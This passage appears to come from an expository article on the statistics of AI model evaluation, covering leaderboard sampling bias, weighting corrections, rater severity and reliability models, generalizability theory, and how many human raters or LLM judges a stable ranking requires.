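Even the win rate within a single pair can be biased when early results decide who gets more votes. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and the evaluator is looking for strong models. The evaluator always asks for a second vote if A wins the first, but only one time in four if A loses. A's win rate then averages 41 percent instead of 50, because a second vote can offset a lucky first win more often than an unlucky first loss.

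Chiang and colleagues correct this by dividing each result by the probability with which the rule selected the pair, then averaging over all rounds. In the example, a second-round win counts as one if it follows a win and as four if it follows a loss, and the estimate averages exactly 50 percent. The weighting also makes the estimate noisier. One time in 16, A loses the first vote, gets a second despite having only a one-in-four chance of it, and wins, so the estimate is (0 + 4)/2, or 200 percent. Such extremes average out over many votes. The weighting works only if the rule gives every pair some chance of selection. Frauen and colleagues' method has the same requirement, and also requires that, for a given prompt, the choice of pair is unrelated to how the rater would vote.

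The Bradley–Terry strengths need no weights if the statistical model is exactly right, since the fit already accounts for the strength of each opponent. If the model is only an approximation, perhaps because some AI models beat each other in cycles, the fitted strengths depend on which pairs met most often. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of its selection probability here too. The weighted fit estimates the strengths that would result if every pair met equally often, which restores the balance lost through uneven sampling. The loss of precision can be small. In the three-model example, weighting raises the standard error of the gap between A and B from 0.14 to 0.15, still below the 0.20 from equal counts.

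### Unequal sampling on the leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena did not follow its published rule in practice. They analyzed about two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports the share of each day's Chatbot Arena comparisons that included a given model between January and March 2025. The highest daily share was 34 percent for models from Google and OpenAI, 22 percent for xAI, 17.9 percent for Meta and 3.3 percent for Reka, a smaller company. The paper counts 205 of the 243 models as having almost stopped appearing. If the other 38 had been sampled equally, each would have appeared in about 5 percent of comparisons.

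A one-day peak may only mean that a new model needed votes quickly. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. These totals also depend on how many models each company submitted, so they do not show the effect of the sampling rate alone.

Unequal sampling makes the scores of rarely shown models less certain and gives the makers of frequently shown models more user prompts to learn from, but it does not by itself raise or lower a properly weighted score. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Chatbot Arena data by raising its share of a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena prompts.

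Dropping models can do more direct harm. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues gradually changed the prompts from one task to another. Model B beat D 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent on the second. When they removed D halfway through, B's early wins still counted, and the final ranking was different than when D stayed. Real prompts also change over time, with the share in Russian growing from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. An adaptive rule that stops comparing pairs once their results look settled carries the same risk.

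Singh and colleagues also objected that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, so picking the higher score biases the result upward.

Arena, the company that now runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that the gain from private testing is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive. It also objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed items and an LLM judge, so gains there are weak evidence of gains on the live leaderboard. Arena gave a figure of 40.9 percent for open models, compared with 8.8 percent for open-source models. Most of that gap comes from different definitions, because Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight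 and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent.

Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but not a statistical one. A rule based on uncertainty would show a leading model less often once it had plenty of votes. Singh and colleagues recommended returning to the 2024 rule for this reason.

Arena's current policy is closer to equal sampling. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 30, 2026) states that public models are typically equally likely to be selected, though some, such as new or leading models, are given a higher probability. Every comparison includes at least one public model, and at least 20 percent are between two public models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began using an improved scheme that gives less weight to the most common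 kinds of comparison, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Arena maintains that the weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities, but weighting cannot supply the votes that a retired model would have received on newer prompts.

### Choosing prompts instead of pairs

Lee offers a counterargument to adaptive allocation, though it concerns which prompts to use, not which models to compare. In Lee's setting, an evaluator compares two models using B judgments, with prompts sorted into types such as coding and writing. Type i makes up a share wᵢ of all prompts and receives Nᵢ of the judgments, and the better model's margin on it is δᵢ. The evidence that the models differ grows with the sum of Nᵢδᵢ². Lee proves that proportional allocation, Nᵢ = Bwᵢ, is minimax-optimal in the sense that no other allocation improves the worst case by more than a constant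 factor.

The proof uses the worst case for each split, in which the whole difference between the models lies in the prompt type with the fewest judgments relative to its share of prompts. Suppose coding and writing each make up half of the prompts, and the budget is 400 judgments. An even split guarantees 200 judgments on whichever type reveals the difference, while a split of 300 and 100 guarantees only 100. If the difference is spread evenly over the types, every split yields the same evidence, so using judgments to look for the best type gains nothing.

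Screening can help when most of the difference between models comes from a few types. In Lee's two-stage method, the evaluator first collects a few judgments on every type, then uses the rest on the 10 to 30 percent of types with the largest apparent margins. Lee tested this by resampling existing votes. On Chatbot Arena data, it did not improve the average chance of detecting a difference, and it sometimes made detection less likely. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance from 6.7 to 8.1 percent over 15 pairs of models, with most of the gain in a few pairs. A model that wins on the selected types may lose on the rest, so an evaluator who wants an overall verdict must weight the types back to their original shares.

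The theorem gives no reason to compare every pair of models equally often, and Lee's sample-size formula assigns many times more judgments to close pairs than to lopsided ones. But the theorem does rule out making up for too few judgments through clever prompt selection when the difference between the models is spread thinly across prompts. Lee found that changing the benchmark can help more. Results varied from prompt to prompt about 1.5 times as much on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, but MT-Bench's small, curated set of prompts covers fewer of the things that people ask.

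Adaptive choice helps more when the evaluator wants to know which model suits which prompt. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) compared adaptive with uniform sampling for this purpose on MT-Bench. After 100 rounds, adaptive sampling's recommendations were right almost 80 percent of the time, while uniform sampling's were only slightly better than guessing.

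## The case for correcting rater differences with a statistical model

People who favor statistical correction think any connected plan will do if the evaluator then estimates how the raters differ and adjusts for it. Yates's hand calculation corrects for rater severity in a balanced plan, and a computer can do the same for an unbalanced one. Newer methods also estimate how reliable each rater is and give careless raters less weight.

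### Fixed and random rater effects

An analysis with fixed rater effects treats each rater's severity as an unknown constant of any size, so all the evidence about the models comes from differences between scores by the same rater. An analysis with random rater effects treats the severities as draws from a population with variance s², so a rater's average score also carries some information about the models. If rater 1 gives A, B and C low scores overall, rater 1 may be severe or the three models may be weak, and the weight given to each explanation depends on how much raters usually vary.

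Shah (1964), in *Use of Inter-Block Information to Obtain Uniformly Better Estimators*, traces this use of block totals to papers that Yates published in 1939 and 1940. For a balanced design with noise variance σ², the variance of an estimated difference between two models becomes

2k / [λv/σ² + (r − λ)/(σ² + ks²)]

The term λv/σ² comes from comparisons within raters, and the other term comes from comparisons between raters' totals. When s² is very large, the between-rater term vanishes and the formula reduces to the fixed-effects formula. The variances on one item in the seven-model plan are as follows.

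| Standard deviation of severity | Raw averages | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67σ² | 0.86σ² | 0.67σ² |
| Half that of the noise | 0.78σ² | 0.86σ² | 0.74σ² |
| Same as the noise | 1.11σ² | 0.86σ² | 0.80σ² |
| Twice that of the noise | 2.44σ² | 0.86σ² | 0.84σ² |

Random effects are at least as good as either alternative in every row. But the table is calculated as if the evaluator knew s² and σ². In practice the evaluator has to estimate them from the same scores, and seven raters give only a rough idea of how much raters vary.

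Random effects also give estimates when a plan is disconnected. Suppose raters 1 to 3 read only A, B and C, raters 4 to 6 read only D, E and F, and everyone covers the same 100 items. Severity and noise both have a standard deviation of one point. Fixed effects cannot give an estimate of the difference between A and D. With random effects, the estimate is the difference between their average scores, with a standard error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.08 for the difference between A and B. Adding more items would hardly improve the comparison of A with D, because each group would still have only three raters.

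The estimate also assumes that the two groups of raters come from the same population. If raters 1 to 3 are specialists who score every AI model a point lower, D's estimate will be a point too high, and the error can't be detected from the scores. Randomly assigning raters to groups justifies the assumption, but random assignment is part of the plan, not the statistical model. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation*, which concerns educational tests, found that ability estimates were biased under nested designs, in which separate raters score separate groups of test takers.

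For scores on a fixed scale, testing researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model instead of the additive model. The Rasch model sets the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 equal to the AI model's ability, minus the item's difficulty, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that step of the scale. A severe rater then takes fewer points off a nearly perfect answer than off a mediocre one, which is more realistic than a constant penalty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK's AI Security Institute recommends a broader family of statistical models so that an evaluator can measure an LLM judge's biases and compare the AI models in a single analysis.

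### Giving careless raters less weight

Severity cancels out when a rater chooses between two outputs, but raters still differ in how well they can tell good outputs from bad ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add this to the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a reliability γₖ that multiplies the difference in log-strength:

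P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when every γ is 1. A judge whose γ is near zero votes almost at random. The information that one vote gives about the gap between two models is γ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability in the formula. For a gap of 0.5, the table compares an average judge with the least and most reliable of eight LLM judges in one of Xu and colleagues' experiments.

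| Judge | γ | Prefers the better model | Information per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.046 | 51% | 0.0005 |
| Average judge | 1 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 3.511 | 85% | 1.55 |

One vote from the Kimi judge is worth between six and seven from an average judge and about 2,900 from the DeepSeek judge.

Suppose a careful judge with a γ of 2 prefers model A to model B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and a careless judge with a γ of 0.05 prefers B in 60 of 100. Pooling the votes gives A a win rate of 56.5 percent. The judge-aware fit estimates a gap between the models at which the careful judge would prefer A 72.7 percent of the time, so the careless judge's 100 votes move the estimate by only 0.3 percentage points.

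The evaluator estimates the γs and the models' strengths together, choosing the values that make the observed votes most likely. A judge gets a high γ if their votes follow the ranking that best fits everyone's votes, and a low one if their votes look random. Only the ratios between the γs matter, because doubling all of them and halving every gap in strength leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 comparisons each from MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and scored answers. They also collected 36,000 new comparisons of 45 models by 18 LLM judges. On Chatbot Arena, with ten LLM judges and 20 models, the judge-aware ranking correlated at 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the unweighted ranking. Swapping three pairs of neighboring models would produce a correlation of 0.9955. GPT-4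 moved from third place to first, but the order of the top three models remained uncertain because their scores were within 0.03 of each other and their confidence intervals were more than 0.4 wide.

The gain was larger in a deliberately uneven panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, where the rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference favors the method because it was also a judge-aware ranking, computed from the full data. Xu and colleagues also report that weighting narrowed the average confidence interval for the 45 models from 0.211 to 0.185. This is weak evidence of greater precision, because the distance between the best and worst models shrank proportionally more, from 2.21 to 1.84.

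### Disagreement and guessing

A single γ per judge can stretch or shrink the differences between models, but it can't reverse their order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer to a coding question, A, is correct but terse, and another, B, is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A, while two general-purpose judges prefer B. If each judge casts the same number of votes, A beats B only 31 percent of the time, and collecting more votes makes B's lead look more certain.

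Their method, HJA, adds a term for each judge's particular liking for each model, so the log-odds become γₖ(μᵢ − μⱼ) + (dₖᵢ − dₖⱼ). Here μ is the panel's consensus score and d is the judge's departure from it. To limit the number of unknowns, HJA restricts the departures to a few shared patterns. In the coding example, it reports both the consensus for B and the expert's preference for A, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to believe the panel or the expert.

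Yu and colleagues compared the three approaches on the data sets Xu and colleagues had used. The table shows how often each approach correctly predicted held-out votes.

| Data | Bradley–Terry | With γ | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues' 45 models | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Adding γ alone made almost no difference to these predictions. It helped more when Yu and colleagues added noisy judges to the panel. On Chatbot Arena, with the fewest noisy judges, ranking stability rose from 0.47 to 0.77 with γ and to 0.95 with HJA. But on MT-Bench, γ reduced stability from 0.92 to 0.67.

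For human raters, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a different account of carelessness. In their method, BBQ, a rater judges properly with probability q and guesses the rest of the time:

P(rater prefers i to j) = q · πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) + (1 − q)/2

Under BBQ, a rater with a q of 0.4 picks the better output at most 70 percent of the time, however obvious the difference. A judge with a low but positive γ would almost always pick the better output if the difference were large enough. BBQ therefore suits people who sometimes stop paying attention, while γ suits judges who miss fine distinctions.

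Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters in each data set thousands of times and counted how often each method found the best model. In a study of 28 image-compression models, BBQ succeeded 61 percent of the time with unscreened raters, compared with 24 percent for a similar method that ignored rater quality. Screening the raters helped more than modeling their carelessness, since both methods succeeded at least 98 percent of the time with raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and displays. Agreement over the whole ranking hardly differed between the methods in any data set. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image-compression study.

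### Thirty models under six plans

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) varied both the plan and the analysis. They simulated 30 models under six plans: uniform, Swiss, stratified, hub-and-spoke, multi-hub and popularity-based. A Swiss tournament pairs competitors with similar records, and a hub-and-spoke plan compares every model with a central one. Scores made up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the data, and pairwise votes the rest. Katoch and colleagues ran 50 trials of each combination.

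Their hybrid analysis estimates a single ability for each model, using a Bradley–Terry formula for votes and a many-facet Rasch formula for scores, with corrections for judges' biases. In almost all settings, it needed fewer judgments to recover the true ranking than raw win rates or average scores did. The difference was largest under the Swiss, stratified and multi-hub plans, where win rates and average scores stopped improving well short of the hybrid's accuracy, even with the most data.

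So the plan matters a lot when the analysis is crude, and a better analysis can make up for much of a poor plan. But the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from correcting for judges. Some of it may come from allowing for the strength of each model's opponents, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model also does. That model was not among the alternatives tested. None of the six plans guaranteed exact balance, either.

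A balanced plan gives some protection against careless judges without estimating any γs. If every judge compares every pair equally often, a careless judge pulls all the win rates toward 50 percent. This makes the ranking less precise, but a stronger model still has a higher expected win rate than a weaker one. If careless judges instead handle most of one strong model's comparisons, that model's lead shrinks and it may fall behind weaker models. The judge-aware analysis is therefore most useful when judges are unevenly assigned to models.

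Some of the biases that Katoch and colleagues corrected were avoidable. In their MT-Bench data, the GPT-4 judge tended to favor the second answer, and Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first. Balancing the positions would have prevented Claude-v1 from gaining this advantage. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they disagreed about one pair of models in ten.

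### Agreement is not accuracy

Methods that learn reliability from the votes give more weight to judges who agree with each other. If four of five judges favor answers with a confident tone, which is unrelated to correctness, and the fifth considers only correctness, the ranking that best fits the votes will be a ranking by tone. The four will get high γs and the fifth will get a γ near zero, so the corrected ranking will be worse than a simple average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that γ measures reliability relative to the fitted ranking, not objective correctness, and that their method assumes judges make independent errors.

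Yu and colleagues tested this by adding a source that always favored certain models and supplied about as many votes as all the other judges combined. The table shows how well each method's new ranking correlated with its ranking from the original data.

| Data | Bradley–Terry | With γ | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
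| Xu and colleagues' 45 models | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

HJA did better on three of the four data sets, but its ranking was still badly distorted on two of those. On the fourth, all three methods partly reversed the original order.

Only outside evidence can reveal a bias that all the judges share, so one remedy is to have people check a random sample of the LLM judge's work. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calls this two-stage sampling. The LLM judge rates all N outputs, people rate a random n of them, and the evaluator combines the results:

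estimate = average predicted human score over all N outputs + average of (human score − prediction) over the n checked outputs

The simplest prediction is the LLM judge's own score. If the judge's scores average 7.5 and people score the checked outputs an average of 0.8 points lower than the judge did, the estimate is 6.7. People have to check more outputs if the judge is poor, but the correction still works because the evaluator controls which outputs people check and knows each output's chance of selection.

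Let n* be the number of human ratings that the study would need without an LLM judge, and R² the share of the variance in human scores that the LLM judge's scores predict. Kim's formula for the required number of human ratings can be rearranged as

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, having the LLM judge rate 400 outputs reduces the number of human ratings needed from 200 to about 93, and having it rate 2,000 reduces the number to 65. The number cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many outputs the LLM judge rates.

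The evaluator needs slightly fewer checks if they check fewer outputs of the kinds that the LLM judge rates accurately. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other. Checking 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total, gives the same precision as checking about 101 spread evenly. A bad split, with 150 from the first half and 45 from the second, takes 195 checks to reach that precision.

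To compare AI models, the evaluator needs a sample of human ratings for each model, because a single correction for all of them would miss a bias toward one. Kim's method also treats human ratings as the standard. If the human raters differ in severity, the evaluator still has to decide which raters check which items.

### Too little data per rater

Correction adds at least one unknown for each rater, and incomplete designs leave less data to estimate it because each rater does only part of the work. A rater who tosses a coin has a 17 percent chance of agreeing with the true order in at least seven of ten votes on clear-cut pairs. With 40 votes, the chance of agreeing at least 70 percent of the time is below 1 percent. Aczel and colleagues suggest that an older reliability method, Crowd-BT, performed poorly on some crowdsourced data because the raters had made fewer than 40 comparisons each.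 BBQ had no advantage over ignoring rater quality when there were few raters or few comparisons per rater. Xu and colleagues also found that, on a small budget, spreading the comparisons over more LLM judges could make the ranking worse.

Pairs of closely matched models help little in estimating a rater's reliability. When two models are equally strong, every rater should split their votes evenly, whatever their γ. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, votes are most informative about γ when the rater would prefer the better model about 92 percent of the time. An adaptive plan should therefore include some lopsided pairs, because comparing only close rivals makes it hard to tell careful raters from careless ones.

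A wrong statistical model causes a different problem, which more data cannot fix. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as votes accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The same can happen to the judge-aware model if a judge's reliability depends on the task, because the model gives each judge a single γ that averages over such differences. Llama 4 Scout's γ was a twentieth of Qwen 2.5 7B's on MT-Bench, but about a third higher than Qwen's in the uneven panel of eight judges.

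### How much overlap the plan must supply

Connectedness is a minimum requirement. Xu and colleagues held the total number of comparisons among their 45 models fixed but spread them over fewer of the 990 possible pairs. With 44 pairs, just enough to link all the models, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.61 with the ranking from the full set of pairs. The rank correlation rose to 0.82 with 88 pairs and stayed between 0.82 and 0.91 as they added more. This suggests that many connected plans are good enough, though not all of them.

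The rating schedule has to link raters as well as AI models. McEwen (2018), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs on Results from Many-Facets-Rasch Model Analyses*, studied this problem in educational testing, where a schedule can leave disconnected groups of raters and test takers whose adjusted scores are not on the same scale. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of linking raters. When two raters scored every test taker, it mattered little whether a rater shared many test takers with two colleagues or one test taker with each of many colleagues. When most test takers had only one rater, the best arrangement was for all the raters to score the same linking set. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large linking set that covers the full range of scores.

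An evaluator with ten raters and 1,000 outputs could have all ten score the same 40 outputs, chosen to range from poor to excellent, and divide the other 960 among them. That takes 1,360 ratings, compared with 2,000 if two raters score every output. Each rater scores 136 outputs, and the evaluator can compare the raters' severity directly on the 40 they all scored.

HJA needs more overlap because, in its standard form, each judge's own comparisons must link all the models. A judge of 45 models therefore has to compare at least 44 different pairs. LLM judges can do that cheaply, but a rater who only reads A, B and C cannot meet the condition. Rotating the seven-model plan's blocks from item to item lets every rater meet it, because each rater then compares all 21 pairs over seven items.

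## When raters disagree about which model is better

Raters' scores can mislead an evaluator because of severity, random error and rater-by-model interaction, which is a rater's particular liking for a model. A balanced design with adjusted scores removes the effect of severity, and using more items averages out random error. Neither removes the interaction, because it persists from item to item.

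### One rater's favorite

In the seven-model plan, rater 1 reads A, B and C. If this rater gives A δ points more than other raters would, A's total and rater 1's block total both rise by δ. The adjustment subtracts a third of the block total from the total of each model in the block, so Q_A rises by 2δ/3 while Q_B and Q_C each fall by δ/3. Each estimate is 3/7 of the model's Q, so A's estimate rises by 2δ/7 and those of B and C each fall by δ/7.

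| Gap | Shift in the seven-block plan | Shift if all seven raters read all seven models |
|---|---|---|
| A over B or C | 3δ/7 | δ/7 |
| A over D, E, F or G | 2δ/7 | δ/7 |
| B or C over D, E, F or G | −δ/7 | 0 |

The adjustment wrongly treats part of A's bonus as leniency toward the whole block, which lowers B's score relative to D's even though rater 1 judged B fairly.

The error is larger if everyone who reads a model happens to like it. Only raters 1, 2 and 3 read A. If all three give it an extra δ that the other four would not, A's lead over every other model grows by δ, compared with 3δ/7 if all seven had read it. You cannot detect this from the scores, because they would be the same if A were better.

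If the blocks rotate from item to item, each rater reads every model three times over seven items, and rater 1's liking for A adds only δ/7 to A's lead, the same as in the complete plan. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one point, and raters' likings for particular models vary independently with a standard deviation of half a point. With seven raters and 100 items, the standard errors of the difference between two models are about as follows.

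| Plan | Judgments | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same blocks on every item | 2,100 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Rotated blocks | 2,100 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Complete | 4,900 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Rotation is almost as precise as the complete plan, with fewer than half as many judgments. More items would hardly help any of the three plans. With unlimited items, the standard error would be 0.46 with the same blocks and 0.27 with rotation, because the seven raters' preferences would not cancel out.

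### Two Emojis of Difference

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited a benchmark they had built. Eight language models used one to five emojis to express the emotion of each of 17,100 sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi. Three fluent Bangla speakers then scored the emojis for 290 of the Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. Each rater scored all eight models on every sentence, giving 6,960 scores.

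The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. These differences in severity accounted for 22.1 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 0.7 percent for differences between the models. Severity doesn't harm the comparison of models here, because every rater scored every model, but the interaction between raters and models does. An analysis of variance calculates a mean square for each source of variation by dividing its sum of squares by its degrees of freedom.

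| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 11.85 |
| Rater-by-model interaction | 14 | 20.25 |
| Residual noise | 4,046 | 0.64 |

An F test divides the models' mean square by an error term, which should represent how large that mean square would be if the models did not differ. Using the residual noise as the error term gives F(7, 4046) = 18.62, which is very strong evidence that the models differ, but using the interaction gives F(7, 14) = 0.59 (p = 0.76), which is no evidence of a difference.

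The result depends on the error term because one test covers only these three raters and the other covers Bangla speakers in general. Even if Bangla speakers in general liked the eight models equally, three particular speakers would still have favorites, which would not cancel exactly. Some models would therefore score higher on average, and with 290 sentences the gaps would be far too large for residual noise to explain. So a large F against the residual shows only that these three raters, taken together, scored the models differently. The interaction mean square shows how large the gaps would be if they came from the raters' favorites alone. Since it is larger than the models' mean square, those favorites are enough to explain the ranking.

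Evaluators often average the raters' scores and then run a paired test over items, which in effect uses the residual as the error term. On these data, that test gives significant differences for 19 of the 28 pairs of models, while a test that uses the rater as the unit of replication gives none. The models may still differ, since a test based on three raters can detect only large, consistent differences. But all three raters agreed on which model was better in only five pairs, fewer than the seven expected if they had chosen at random.

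Sadab and Sakhawat also recomputed the ranking without each rater in turn.

| Raters | Winner | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| Without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 |
| Without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4 |
| Without the third | Mistral Large | 8 |

The paper's abstract says that removing any one rater changes the winner, but its results show a change in two of the three cases.

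### Why 27 raters, and why more items cannot help

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, uses the sizes of these sources of variation to predict how reliable a different study would be. For the average scores of models in a fully crossed study, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵣ/nᵣ + σ²ₚₛ/nₚ + σ²ₚₛᵣ/(nₚnᵣ))

Here nₚ is the number of items and nᵣ the number of raters. The variance σ²ₛ comes from real differences between models, σ²ₛᵣ from rater-by-model interaction, σ²ₚₛ from models doing better on some items than others, and σ²ₚₛᵣ from residual noise. G is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum for it.

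Sadab and Sakhawat's figures imply that the variance between models, σ²ₛ, is about 0.012 and the variance of the model-by-rater interaction, σ²ₛᵣ, is about 0.068. With three raters, the interaction term is 0.068/3, or 0.023, almost twice the variance between models, and G is only 0.34. More sentences would shrink only the other two error terms, which already total just 0.001, so G would still be about 0.35 with three raters and unlimited sentences.

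For G to reach 0.8, the error terms must add up to at most a quarter of σ²ₛ, which is 0.003. With 290 sentences, that requires 27 raters, which reduces the interaction term to 0.0025. For G to reach 0.9, 70 raters are needed.

The figure of 27 raters is probably too low. Its calculation assumes that the whole observed spread between the models' averages is real, even though the raters' favorites alone could have produced a larger one. If the real differences are smaller, the study needs more raters, and if there are none, no number of raters can produce a meaningful ranking.

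An evaluator can use more raters without collecting more judgments. If 27 raters divided the 290 sentences so that three of them scored each one, the total would still be 6,960 scores, with each rater covering about 32 sentences. With the same variances, G would be about 0.77. The evaluator would have to recruit and train nine times as many people, each doing a ninth as much scoring.

Three raters on one narrow task is an extreme case, and estimates from so few people are imprecise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which concerns the appropriateness of language learners' responses, reliability was 0.69 for one human rater and 0.87 for the average of three. Both papers measured agreement about individual responses, not about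 models. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared rankings of search systems based on single annotators' judgments. Two of the four annotators gave rankings close to the reference, but the other two put the reference's top system 12th and 8th. To find out how large the interaction between raters and models is, an evaluator therefore needs a small pilot in which every rater scores every model on several items, as Sadab and Sakhawat recommend.

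### Raters per item and raters in total

Much of the recent work on this subject concerns how many people should rate each item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated human ratings of, for example, the toxicity of online comments, along with two models that predict these ratings, one slightly worse than the other. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few to tell the models apart. With 1,000 items, comparing the models' average errors required at least 25 ratings per item. Counting how often each model came closer to the human average instead worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item.

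Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report a similar pattern for categorical ratings. Checking a model against the majority opinion requires more items, while capturing the range of opinion requires more raters, often more than ten per item. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well between items and raters.

Riley and colleagues reached a different conclusion for machine translation. On a fixed budget, rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Ranking by average score does not require an accurate score for each document, but comparing with the range of human opinion on each item does.

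The interaction term in the generalizability formula depends on the total number of raters in the study, not the number of ratings per item. If 100 people rated 1,000 items, with one rating per item, their preferences for particular models would largely cancel out, whereas the preferences of three people who rated every item three times would remain.

Homan and colleagues' simulation cannot show this difference, because it treats ratings of different items as independent, as if new people rated each one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, keep track of who gave each rating. In one of their data sets, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. They resampled it either by drawing a set of raters and keeping all their ratings together, or by drawing raters separately for each conversation.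 With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between two simulated models was 0.045 when they kept track of raters and 0.019 when they did not. When the measure was average error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

Another data set used by Pandita and colleagues has online comments in batches of 20, with a separate group of raters for each batch. When they kept the batches intact, detecting a difference took 2,500 ratings instead of 500 for accuracy, and 1,000 instead of 500 for average error. They tested only a few budgets, so these ratios are rough. Errors within a batch are related, which adds variance. If a batch gets strict raters, all 20 comments look worse than they should, and adding more comments to that batch does not correct this.

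When an evaluator divides a benchmark into batches, the effect is smaller if every group of raters judges all the models. A group's severity then doesn't affect the comparisons, though its particular preferences still do.

A stable ranking based on human preferences can require many more than 27 raters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 pairwise comparisons of seven speech models from more than 1,900 listeners in ten Indian languages. When they recomputed the ranking from smaller samples, they needed about 100 listeners to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking of all seven models, and about 200 when they compared only five. Even then, the margins of error were too wide to separate models with similar scores.

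### Replacing one LLM judge with another

An evaluator without human ratings may check a result by repeating the evaluation with another company's LLM judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this practice in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Five LLM judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 33 pairings of nine models. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, and each comparison also had one human vote.

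The table shows how closely each judge's ranking matched the one from human votes. For the 23 pairs with a clear winner in the human votes, it also shows how often the judge agreed with the voters when it found a significant difference.

| LLM judge | Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking | Model pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Conclusions that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
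| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. A majority vote of the five judges reached 0.78, worse than either of the best two judges alone.

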